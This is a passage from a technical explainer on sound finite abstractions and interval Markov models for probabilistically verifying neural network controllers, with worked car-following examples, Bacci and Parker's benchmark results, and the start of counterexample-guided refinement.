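# Sound finite abstractions of learned agents: what they can guarantee about behaviour

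## What is a sound finite abstraction, and what does it promise?

A sound finite abstraction is a small probabilistic model that represents a larger system and includes everything that system can do. Here, that system is a learned controller (a trained function, usually a neural network, that picks an action from the current state) and the environment it acts on. Because the small model leaves no behaviour out, an upper bound on its probability of failure also holds for the real system.

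The technique belongs to probabilistic model checking, a branch of formal verification. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since applied it to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots.

### The closed loop

A controller for a car or an aircraft takes distances, speeds and angles as inputs. These are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible inputs, and testing can only try finitely many. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance. A plot of the network's advice shows "climb" throughout one region, but the plot was made by evaluating the network at a finite number of points, and the network could give different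 advice between them.

Some tools can prove which actions the network may output for a whole box of inputs at once. That doesn't establish safety, because whether "climb" is a safe answer depends on where the aircraft goes next and what the network advises there. We therefore need to study the closed loop, in which the controller maps the state to an action, the environment maps the state and action to a new state, and the new state goes back into the controller. This loop is the concrete system, and reasoning about it requires a model of the environment as well as the network's weights.

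If the controller's action depends only on the current state, and the environment's response depends only on that state and action, the loop between them is a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each next state $s'$, whatever happened earlier. (With a continuous state space, it is usually called a Markov process.) One source of chance is hardware faults, which Bacci and Parker model in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, each action has a 0.2 probability of executing twice, so every state has at most two successors.

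Now mark some states as unsafe. The reachability probability $p_k(s)$ is the probability of entering an unsafe state within $k$ steps from $s$, and $k$ is the horizon. It obeys a simple recursion:

$$p_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } k=0\\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is easy to calculate for one starting state, because with two outcomes per step, seven steps lead to at most 128 end points. But a safety claim has to cover a whole region of starting states, which would require infinitely many such calculations.

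### Grouping states

A finite abstraction groups concrete states into finitely many cells and treats each cell as one abstract state. A cell is often a box, such as all states with a gap between 10 and 20 metres and a speed between 26 and 28 metres per second.

In a stochastic system, even a single concrete state can lead to several cells, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as a main difference from the deterministic case. Grouping states into cells adds another kind of uncertainty, because the abstraction doesn't record where in a cell the system is. Two states in the same cell may get different actions from the controller, and even the same action may take them to different cells. Assigning probabilities to the system's position within a cell requires an assumption about how states are distributed there.

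A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent both. It is a Markov chain with a choice in each state, where each choice has its own probabilities for the next state. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives the example of a machine that can attempt a task by a safe procedure (success 0.3, otherwise start again) or a risky one (success 0.5, otherwise complete failure). An adversary is a rule that settles every choice. The probability of failure is 0 under an adversary that always picks the safe procedure and 0.5, the maximum, under one that picks the risky procedure at the first attempt. So an MDP has a minimum and a maximum probability of failure instead of a single one. Forejt and colleagues list several uses for these choices, including standing in for parts of a system that are unknown or too complicated to model, which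 is how abstraction uses them.

To build their MDP, Bacci and Parker divide each abstract state into parts so that the network picks a single action throughout each part. Each part becomes one choice in the MDP. For each choice and each possible fault, they compute a box that is sure to contain every state the system could move to. They keep the fault probabilities unchanged, and they count an abstract state as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe.

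### Soundness as an inequality

Write $\hat p_k(\hat s)$ for the maximum probability, over all adversaries, of reaching an unsafe abstract state within $k$ steps from the abstract state $\hat s$. The central theorem in Bacci and Parker is that

$$p_k(s)\le \hat p_k(\hat s)\quad\text{for every concrete state } s \text{ in } \hat s.$$

The proof is by induction on $k$. An unsafe state lies in a cell that counts as unsafe, so both sides equal 1. For a safe state with no steps left, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. With $k$ steps left, the concrete state lies in one part of its cell, and that part is one of the MDP's choices. Each random outcome takes the state into the cell that the MDP lists for that outcome, where the inequality already holds for $k-1$ steps. Summing these inequalities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, shows that the left-hand side is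 at most the value of that choice, which is at most the maximum over all choices.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a more general definition that also covers other kinds of finite model. For each abstract state and action, it specifies a set of allowed probability distributions over the next cells. The abstraction is sound if, for every concrete state in the cell, the true distribution belongs to that set. The set may also contain many other distributions. In the paper's worked example, which uses an interval MDP (a model that gives a range for each transition probability), the set includes a distribution that gives two cells zero probability, although the real system lands in one or the other at least a fifth of the time.

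A low abstract bound proves the concrete system safe to that degree, but a high one may result from real danger or from the grouping alone.

### One car, four models

Suppose one car follows another, and the model tracks only the gap between them in metres, not their speeds. Each second, the controller brakes if the gap is under 16 and otherwise closes up. Braking widens the gap by 4, but one time in ten the brakes fail and the gap shrinks by 4. Closing up also shrinks it by 4. The abstraction divides the possible gaps into three cells: near (under 10, which is unsafe), middle (10 to under 20) and far (20 or more).

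The true failure probability can be worked out by hand. From 12 metres the controller brakes. With probability 0.1 the gap falls to 8 metres, which is unsafe. Otherwise it grows to 16, and the controller then closes it to 12 again. Failure is therefore possible once every two steps, so its probability is 0.1 within two steps and $1-0.9^5$, about 0.41, within ten. No other starting gap in the middle cell gives a higher failure probability.

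An abstraction that represents the middle cell by its midpoint is unsound. At 15 metres the controller brakes, and the gap becomes 19 or 11. Both are in the middle cell, so the model has no route to the near cell, and its failure probability is zero at every horizon. A model that assumes gaps are spread evenly over the middle cell is also unsound. One brake failure would take 40% of those gaps into the near cell, so the model moves there with probability 0.04 per step. Its failure probability within two steps is 0.08, which is still below the true worst case.

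The sound construction splits the middle cell by action. At gaps from 10 to 16, the car brakes. If the brakes work, the new gap is between 14 and 20, in the middle cell. If they fail, it is between 6 and 12, which overlaps the near cell, so the maximum is computed as if the car had reached the near cell. At gaps from 16 to 20, the car closes up and stays in the middle cell. Braking gives the higher probability of reaching the near cell at every step, so the bound on reaching it within two steps is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$.

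A sound abstraction can still give an uninformative bound. Suppose the model records only that both actions occur somewhere in the middle cell, and so allows either action from any point in it. Closing up from 12 metres leads directly to an unsafe gap. The real controller never does this, but the model allows it, so the bound is 1.

| Model of the middle cell | Within 2 steps | Within 10 steps | Sound? |
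|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gaps spread evenly | 0.08 | 0.34 | No |
| Split by action | 0.19 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Either action anywhere | 1 | 1 | Yes, but useless |
| True worst case | 0.10 | 0.41 | |

Even the good model has slack. After a successful stop, the real gap is at least 14 metres, so a brake failure in the next second cannot make it unsafe. But the model records only that the gap is in the middle cell, so it allows the worst position in that cell again at every step. With cells 2 metres wide, the slack disappears in this example, because every gap in a cell then moves to the same next cells with the same probabilities (a grouping called a bisimulation).

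The same thing happens with trained networks. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) includes a car-following benchmark in which the gap starts between 3 and 10 metres and the car ahead drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The paper's sound upper bounds on the probability of a collision within seven steps range from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the shape and size of the cells. In another benchmark, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Rectangular cells gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure, while octagonal cells, with the other settings unchanged, gave 0. The controller was therefore completely safe over those 20 steps, and the 0.63 came entirely from using rectangular cells.

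### Three strengths of claim

People use the word "guarantee" for numbers with quite different kinds of justification, and much disagreement in this area goes away once they say which kind they mean.

A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every concrete state and input the model covers. For example, Katz and colleagues show that from any state 40 seconds before two aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605. The bound is on a probability, but it holds for every such starting state, however unlikely. It does depend on the model of the environment, which here includes a pilot who, after an alert, accelerates against the advice 20% of the time. If real pilots do so more often, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to them.

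A statistical guarantee holds with a stated confidence, for data drawn as the method assumes. It might say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 journeys from a given distribution end in failure. A thousand independent journeys without a failure are enough to justify that claim, because if the true failure rate were 0.003 or more, the probability of seeing no failures would be at most $0.997^{1000}$, just under 5%. Statistical model checking works in a similar way, by simulating many random runs. By a standard bound due to Okamoto, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, whether the system has ten states or infinitely many. But the guarantee covers the average over the distribution of starting states, so it can hold even if the agent fails from some rare ones.

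The stated confidence level must also hold. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a procedure sound only if, for every possible true value, its intervals contain that value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. Many tools fail this test because they use approximations based on the central limit theorem. For example, after a thousand runs without a failure, the textbook Wald interval for the failure probability contains only zero, even if failures are possible.

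An estimate is a number computed from a fitted model without proof that the model covers the concrete system. For example, a Markov chain fitted to a month of driving logs might give a failure probability of 0.002, which may be very close to the true value. The result from the evenly spread car model above is also an estimate, and so is a simulation average without a valid interval. Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from various starting points and found probabilities a little below their proven bounds. They treat the simulations as a good approximation and the bounds as the guarantee, which seems the right way to use the two together.

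Some results combine two kinds of guarantee. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation* (2025) builds an abstraction from data and then bounds its failure probability by model checking. It concludes that, with confidence $\alpha$ in the dataset, a run is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. Here $\beta$ bounds the probability that chance events during a run make it unsafe, while $1-\alpha$ bounds the probability that the data was misleading, in which case the bound $\beta$ may not hold.

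### What a model checker takes in and gives out

Once the finite model exists, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the maximum. The best-known ones are PRISM and Storm. They need two inputs. One is the model: states, choices, transition probabilities, and labels such as "unsafe" on some of the states. The other is a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens in what order. The usual logic here is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), and a query in PRISM's syntax looks like this:

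`P<0.05 [ F<=10 "unsafe" ]`

F stands for "eventually" and `<=10` for the horizon, so the query checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps is below 0.05. On an MDP, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains, the result is true only if the bound holds for every possible adversary. The variant `Pmax=? [ F<=10 "unsafe" ]` returns the maximum probability over all adversaries. On the split-by-action model of the car it would return 0.65, so the first query would be false.

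Besides the number, the checker can return an adversary that attains it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. For the full game, which has 22,469 states, Storm computes a maximum winning probability of 0.6314 and a rule for which fruit to pick. Checkers can handle much larger models when the models are regular enough. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of Bluetooth with Markov chains of more than $10^{10}$ states.

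The guarantee also depends on the solver, which was a weak point for a long time. The default method for properties without a step limit is value iteration, which starts from zero and applies the recursion repeatedly until the values hardly change. The values approach the true maximum from below, so if they rise slowly, the program may stop far too early. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that this affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived ones. Volk and colleagues demonstrate the effect by loosening the precision setting from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1, which changes the result for the orchard game from 0.6314 to 0.5815. An underestimate is dangerous for a safety bound because a number below the abstract maximum may also be below the concrete failure probability.

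According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago. The fix is to compute a second sequence that approaches the maximum from above and stop when the two sequences are close. Fixed-horizon queries don't have this problem because the recursion ends after exactly $k$ rounds.

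## How do interval Markov models bound what a neural controller will do?

The car in the earlier example brakes at every gap below 16 metres. The only randomness is in its brakes, which fail one time in ten wherever the car is, so the finite model can use that exact probability. In many trained controllers, the network instead outputs a probability for each action, and the controller draws an action at random. Bacci and Parker mention several reasons to train such probabilistic policies, including coping with states that the agent can only partly observe and trading off several objectives. The probabilities change from state to state, so within one cell the probability of braking may range from 0.7 to 0.9. Because no single probability is correct for the whole cell, the finite model uses that interval.

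### Probabilities known only to an interval

An interval Markov chain is a Markov chain in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of an exact value. At least one probability distribution must fit within the bounds, so for each state, the lower bounds on its outgoing transitions must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) adds a choice of actions in each state, and each action has its own set of intervals.

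The idea has two separate origins. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) labelled each transition with a set of allowed probabilities, so that they could specify what a probabilistic system may do without fixing every number. One specification refines another if every process that meets the first also meets the second. A sound abstraction uses the same relation, with the finite model as a loose specification and the real controller as one of the many systems that meet it.

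Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) worked on planning, and in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* they proposed intervals partly for grouping states, where the interval covers the different transition probabilities of the states in a group. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents these models as an efficiently solvable special case of MDPs with imprecise parameters. They proved convergence under the assumption that later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so the proofs don't apply to a plain probability of failure. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, removed that assumption and showed that the same kind of iteration converges for reachability probabilities, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the model.

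There are two ways to read an interval. In the standard reading, used in *Consistency and Refinement for Interval Markov Chains*, the model represents the set of all Markov chains whose probabilities fit the intervals, so each transition has one unknown but fixed probability. An abstraction needs a more permissive reading, because the car may be at a different point in a cell each time it enters, and the probability may therefore differ between visits. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call these readings static and dynamic uncertainty. They report that for interval models the two give the same extreme values when there is no step limit. With a step limit, the worst probabilities can depend on how many steps remain, so a sound bound has to allow the probabilities to change at every step.

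### Computing the worst case

To bound the probability of failure, we look for the highest value that any combination of choices and permitted probabilities can produce. Let $V_k(\hat s)$ be that value with $k$ steps left. For unsafe states and for $k=0$, it is the same as in the earlier recursion. Otherwise

$$V_k(\hat s)=\max_j\;\max_{p\in I(\hat s,j)}\;\sum_{\hat s'}p(\hat s')\,V_{k-1}(\hat s'),$$

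where $j$ ranges over the choices in $\hat s$, and $I(\hat s,j)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals for choice $j$. This procedure is called robust value iteration. It differs from the recursion for an ordinary MDP only in the inner maximum over $p$.

That inner maximum looks like an optimisation problem with infinitely many candidates, but sorting solves it. Suilen and colleagues give the algorithm:

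1. Sort the possible next states by their current value $V_{k-1}$, with the most dangerous first.
2. Give every next state its lower bound. The probability left over is the spare budget.
3. Go down the list, raising each state to its upper bound until the budget runs out. The last state to receive anything may get only part of its range.

The result is optimal because the only way to change it is to move probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one, which can't increase the sum. Sorting in the opposite order gives the lowest value. (Suilen and colleagues mostly discuss agents that collect rewards, so they call the double maximum "optimistic". When the target is failure, it's the pessimistic case.)

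An example model has two safe states, A and B, and a fail state. A might stand for a comfortable gap to the car ahead and B for a close one.

| From | To fail | To B | To A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| B | 0.1 to 0.2 | none | 0.8 to 0.9 |

With one step left, only the direct route to failure counts, so the highest values are 0.05 from A and 0.2 from B. With two steps left, the order of danger from A is therefore fail (1), B (0.2), A (0.05). The lower bounds add up to 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.65 = 0.76, which leaves a budget of 0.24. Raising fail to its upper bound uses 0.04 and raising B uses 0.2. Nothing remains for A, which stays at 0.65. The value is

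$$0.05\times1+0.3\times0.2+0.65\times0.05=0.1425.$$

From B, the same procedure gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The third round repeats the calculation with these new values. To find the lowest probability of failure, we assign the budget to A first. A can take all 0.24 of it, so fail and B stay at their lower bounds.

| Steps left | From A, lowest | From A, highest | From B, lowest | From B, highest |
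|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.143 | 0.109 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.126 | 0.314 |

From A, the probability of failure within three steps is between about 0.047 and 0.215, as long as the true probabilities stay within their intervals, even if they vary. Using the midpoint of every interval would give 0.129, which is only an estimate. Using the upper end of every interval would give 0.261, a valid upper bound but a higher one than necessary, because the upper ends from A add up to 1.24 and probabilities must add up to 1.

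The algorithm is fast because it treats each state and choice separately, a property called rectangularity. In a real network, the same weights determine the action probabilities in every cell, so a high value in one cell may rule out a high value in another. Intervals leave out these links, which can only add possibilities, so the bound stays sound but may become looser. Keeping the links makes the computation harder. For models with arbitrary dependencies between states, Suilen and colleagues list even evaluating a fixed policy as NP-hard, at least for discounted rewards.

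### Controllers that always pick the same action

To apply any of this to a network, we must first turn the network into a finite model. Bacci and Parker first did this in 2020, for networks that always pick the same action in a given state. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, doesn't need intervals, because the only chance events are faults with known probabilities. But it must determine which action the network picks in each part of a cell.

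For each action, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks that action. It then computes bounds on this output over a box of states. If the upper bound is below zero, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above zero, the network never picks it there. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on each half, down to a set precision. The finished pieces become the MDP's choices. If a starting region's failure bound is still too high, MOSAIC splits the region and rebuilds that part of the model.

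Bacci and Parker tested this on two standard control problems: a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and both analyses covered seven steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took about 50 minutes. The cart model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. Splitting revealed parts of the pendulum's starting region with a failure bound of zero that the first model had missed. For the cart, Bacci (2021) reports in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that most of the starting region had a bound near 0, with a few outliers as high as 0.33. Analyses of longer horizons ran out of time because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps.

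### Controllers that choose at random

The 2022 method by Bacci and Parker handles networks that output action probabilities. The environment is deterministic, so taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to state $E(s,a)$. All the randomness comes from the policy, which picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$.

The construction has two ingredients. The environment abstraction $\hat E$ takes a set of states and an action and returns a set that contains every possible result. In symbols, $E(s,a)\in\hat E(\hat s,a)$ for every $s$ in $\hat s$. The policy abstraction gives each action a lower and an upper probability that hold throughout the set:

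$$\hat\pi_L(\hat s,a)\;\le\;\pi(s,a)\;\le\;\hat\pi_U(\hat s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } \hat s.$$

As in MOSAIC, each abstract state $\hat s$ is a union of parts $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_m$ that serve as the choices, but the action probabilities may vary a little within a part. For part $\hat s_j$, each action $a$ leads to the abstract state $\hat E(\hat s_j,a)$ with a probability between $\hat\pi_L(\hat s_j,a)$ and $\hat\pi_U(\hat s_j,a)$. If several actions lead to the same abstract state, the lower and upper bounds on reaching it are the sums of those actions' lower and upper bounds. The rule for which abstract states count as unsafe is unchanged.

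For example, suppose a part contains gaps from 12 to 14 metres, and the network brakes there with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Braking adds 4 metres and closing up removes 4. The IMDP moves to the set of gaps from 16 to 18 metres with a probability in [0.7, 0.9] and to the set from 8 to 10 metres with a probability in [0.1, 0.3]. The algorithm starts from the initial region and creates new sets as the system reaches them, up to the chosen horizon. Because it doesn't fix a grid beforehand, the sets may overlap.

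The theorem has the same form as the one for MDPs: $p_k(s)\le V_k(\hat s)$ for every $s$ in $\hat s$. Only the induction step of the proof is new. Let $\hat s_j$ be the part that contains $s$. The true action probabilities at $s$ lie within that part's intervals and add up to 1, so they are among the distributions that the maximum ranges over. Therefore

$$V_k(\hat s)\;\ge\;\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,V_{k-1}(\hat E(\hat s_j,a))\;\ge\;\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,p_{k-1}(E(s,a))\;=\;p_k(s).$$

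The middle inequality holds because $E(s,a)$ lies in $\hat E(\hat s_j,a)$, where the claim already holds for $k-1$ steps.

The proof in the paper's appendix is slightly different and doesn't quite work. It picks the upper end of every interval at once, and as the example with A and B showed, those can add up to more than 1. The IMDP doesn't permit that choice, so the resulting value might exceed the maximum that the solver computes. Using the true probabilities instead, as above, fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

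All of these bounds have a fixed horizon, which is hard to avoid for probabilistic policies. Bacci's thesis also proves some deterministic controllers safe forever, by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. But the probabilistic policies described here give every action some positive probability in every state, so sooner or later they will probably make a run of bad choices that takes the system out of any such set.

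### Bounding the action probabilities

The hard part is finding $\hat\pi_L$ and $\hat\pi_U$ for a network. Bacci and Parker turn the network into a set of constraints and use an optimiser to search the whole cell. Sampling may miss the states that give the extreme values, so intervals estimated from samples can support statistical guarantees but not worst-case ones.

Their networks use ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, $y$, and outputs $z=\max(y,0)$. This function is linear except for a kink at zero, and one yes-or-no variable $d$ is enough to represent the kink:

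$$0\le z-y\le Md,\qquad 0\le z\le M(1-d),\qquad d\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $M$ is a constant at least as large as $|y|$ can get within the cell. If $d=0$, the constraints force $z=y$ and $y \ge 0$. If $d=1$, they force $z=0$ and $y \le 0$. So the constraints permit exactly what the neuron can do. If $M$ is too small, they exclude some real behaviour, and the resulting bounds may be unsound.

Together with linear inequalities that keep the input inside the cell, these constraints for every neuron form a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Two hidden layers of 64 neurons need 128 yes-or-no variables, which have up to $2^{128}$ combinations. The commercial solver, Gurobi, can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one. Even so, according to Bacci, this method handles far fewer cells in a given time than the simpler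 bounds used in MOSAIC.

The network's last layer produces one number per action, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $x_1,\dots,x_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{x_i-x_j}}.$$

Softmax isn't linear, so it can't go into the program directly. Bacci and Parker therefore compute the lowest and highest value of each logit over the cell, $\ell_i$ and $u_i$, which takes two programs per action. They then combine these into bounds on the probabilities. The right-hand form of the equation shows how. Raising $x_j$ makes every term of the sum smaller and so raises $p_j$, while raising any other logit lowers it. The highest conceivable $p_j$ therefore pairs the action's own highest logit with the lowest logits of all the others, and the lowest pairs them the other way round:

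$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{u_i-\ell_j}}\;\le\;p_j\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{\ell_i-u_j}}.$$

For the other actions, the formula in the paper has $1-\ell_i$ where the derivation requires $\ell_i$, and Bacci's thesis has the same expression. Suppose that in some cell the logit for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the logit for accelerating lies between 0 and 1. The correct upper bound on the probability of braking is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88. The printed formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73, which is too low if any state in the cell has logits 2 and 0. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the surrounding text describes the bounds as following from the order of the logits. But if the code used the same expression, the published numbers would not be guaranteed upper bounds.

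Even the correct formula often gives loose bounds, because the highest logit for one action and the lowest logit for another may occur at different points in the cell. In the example above, the bounds allow the probability of braking to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.88. If the logit for braking is always 1 above the other, the true probability is 0.73 throughout the cell. With only two actions, the program can avoid this slack by maximising and minimising the difference between the logits directly. This works because the probability depends only on that difference, which is linear in the network's outputs.

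### Where to split

A large cell may contain states in which the network behaves very differently. Its probability intervals may then run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which makes the failure bound useless. Bacci and Parker define a cell's spread as the largest difference between the upper and lower probability of any action. They split cells until the spread falls below a threshold $\phi$, which they set between 0.1 and 0.5.

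To choose a cut, the algorithm samples 1,000 states from the cell and runs the network on each. It picks the action whose probability varies most across the samples and looks for a cut that separates high probabilities of that action from low ones. For each permitted direction, it sorts the samples along that direction and scores every possible cut by cross-entropy. The score assumes that the network always takes the action on one side of the cut and never takes it on the other, and it penalises each sample more heavily the further the network's actual probability is from that assumption.

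Suppose five samples in a row have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A cut after the third has a cross-entropy of 0.15, and moving the cut by one place in either direction raises it to 0.43. The algorithm picks the direction and position with the lowest cross-entropy. It also gives more weight to rare probability values, so that a large cluster of similar samples doesn't determine the cut alone, and it sets a minimum slice width.

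The sampling doesn't weaken the guarantee, because any division of a cell is sound as long as the bounds for each part are correct, and the optimiser computes those bounds for every part that the algorithm keeps. A wide spread among the samples proves that the true spread is at least as wide, so samples can show that a cell needs splitting. The true spread may still be wider than the sampled one, so when the sampled spread is below $\phi$, the algorithm runs the optimiser to check.

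A small $\phi$ doesn't guarantee a tight result over many steps, because the spread can grow with each step. If a controller takes an action with a probability between 0.9 and 1 at each of two steps, the probability of taking it both times is between 0.81 and 1, so the spread grows from 0.1 to 0.19. Bacci argues that if every step has a spread below $\phi$, the spread for a path of $k$ steps is below $\phi^k$ and so keeps shrinking, but this example shows that the argument doesn't hold in general.

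The rule also considers only the network, not the danger. A cell in which the network behaves uniformly has a small spread, and the algorithm leaves it whole even if one end of it is safe and the other isn't. (Counterexample-guided refinement works differently: it starts from a route to failure in the finite model and splits the cells along it.)

### What the method proved

Bacci and Parker applied the method to three benchmarks, using an ordinary four-core PC and a limit of three hours per run:

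- **Bouncing ball.** The controller either hits the ball downwards with a paddle or does nothing, and failure means that the ball stops bouncing. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The ball starts at a height of 5 to 9, with a speed between −0.1 and 0 (the small start region) or between −1 and 1 (the large one).
- **Cruise control.** This is the car-following benchmark from the previous section. The controller speeds up or slows down by 1 m/s², its initial speed is between 26 and 32 m/s, and its network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons.
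- **Inverted pendulum.** The controller pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. The network is as large as the one for cruise control, but there are three actions and the physics is highly non-linear.

The runs differed in the threshold $\phi$, the shape of the cells (rectangles, octagons, or polygons with edges fitted to the network's decision boundaries), and whether merging was on. With merging on, a new cell that lies entirely inside an existing one isn't added, and the model uses the larger cell instead. This is sound because the larger cell covers everything in the smaller one, but the path then inherits the larger cell's worst case.

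| Benchmark | Steps | Shape | $\phi$ | Merging | States | Minutes | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small start | 20 | Rectangle | 0.1 | Yes | 411 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball, large start | 20 | Rectangle | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 30 | 0.63 |
| Ball, large start | 20 | Rectangle | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 91 | 0.006 |
| Ball, large start | 20 | Octagon | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 33 | 0 |
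| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangle | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 29 | 0.62 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangle | 0.33 | Yes | 10,702 | 85 | 0.084 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Fitted | 0.33 | Yes | 9,234 | 70 | 0.47 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Fitted | 0.33 | No | 14,626 | 113 | 0.038 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagon | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 152 | 0.031 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangle | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 71 | 0.057 |

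Bacci traces the ball's bound of 0.63 to a few very large rectangles. The splitting rule didn't divide them because the network behaved uniformly inside them. Merging then absorbed most of the other cells into them, and they overlapped the unsafe region. Turning merging off cut the bound to 0.006 but tripled the running time. Using octagons with merging still on avoided the problem and took hardly any extra time. An octagon's diagonal edges can represent constraints that a rectangle can't, such as the ball being low only when it's moving fast.

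Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 0, so every sequence of hits and pauses has some chance of occurring. A failure bound of exactly zero therefore means that no sequence of 20 actions can stop the ball from that start region, and a network with any other weights would have been just as safe. The proof about the closed loop is correct, but it doesn't measure how well the network has learned to play. The non-zero bounds for the car and the pendulum do depend on the network's probabilities.

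Fitted polygons reduced the number of cells but gave a worse collision bound than octagons. In one region of the cruise-control problem, Bacci needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons to describe the network's behaviour, but only 25 polygons with fitted edges. Having fewer cells helps only if each of them stays clear of the unsafe states. These cells were large, and with merging on they absorbed their neighbours, as the ball's rectangles had. The collision bound was 0.47, compared with 0.078 for octagons with the same settings.

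The horizons in the table are typically the longest that finished within three hours. For the pendulum, runs timed out at seven steps with rectangles and at six with octagons. Most of the time went into building the IMDP rather than solving it.

### How much of a bound is real danger?

Octagons gave an upper bound of 0.031 for the car, but the true worst case might be 0.03 or 0. A lower bound on the failure probability would help to tell these apart, but Bacci and Parker note that the IMDP's max-min value isn't necessarily one. This value is calculated by taking the lowest probabilities within the intervals, instead of the highest, while still maximising over the choices.

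A choice in this IMDP represents which part of the cell the system is in, not a decision by the controller. Suppose a cell has two parts. From one, the controller fails at the next step with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and from the other with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The max-min value is 0.3, the lowest probability for the more dangerous part. But a state in the other part fails with a probability of at most 0.1, so 0.3 isn't a lower bound for every state in the cell.

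The max-min value may even be too high for the worst state in the cell. The model's computed set of next states usually contains points that the system can't reach, and maximising over choices can select one of them. The model also counts a whole cell as unsafe when only part of it is. A valid lower bound would have to minimise over both the choices and the probabilities, and count a cell as unsafe only if every point in it is unsafe. With large cells, that bound could easily be zero.

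Bacci and Parker suggest using the max-min value to guide refinement instead. Where this value is far below the upper bound, the intervals add a lot of uncertainty, and smaller cells may help. They didn't do this in their experiments, but Bacci lists it as future work, along with using sampled trajectories to decide where to split, so that large cells don't form next to unsafe regions.

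## What happens when the abstraction is too coarse?

If a finite model's failure bound is too high, smaller cells may lower it, but shrinking every cell soon produces too many. Halving a box-shaped cell along every dimension gives 4 cells with two state variables and 4,096 with twelve. Bacci and Parker's cross-entropy rule splits cells according to how the network behaves, while counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) splits the cells that make a violation possible in the finite model.

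### The refinement loop

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described the method for finite systems without probabilities, such as hardware designs. Their finite model has a transition from one cell to another if at least one concrete state in the first cell has a successor in the second. It therefore contains every path of the concrete system, and usually some extra ones. For a safety property, the loop has four steps:

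1. Check whether the finite model can reach an unsafe cell. If it can't, the concrete system is safe and the loop ends.
2. If it can, take the path that the model checker returns. This is the counterexample.
3. Follow that path in the concrete system, keeping track of which concrete states are reachable at each step. If a concrete run follows it to the end, the system is unsafe and the loop ends.
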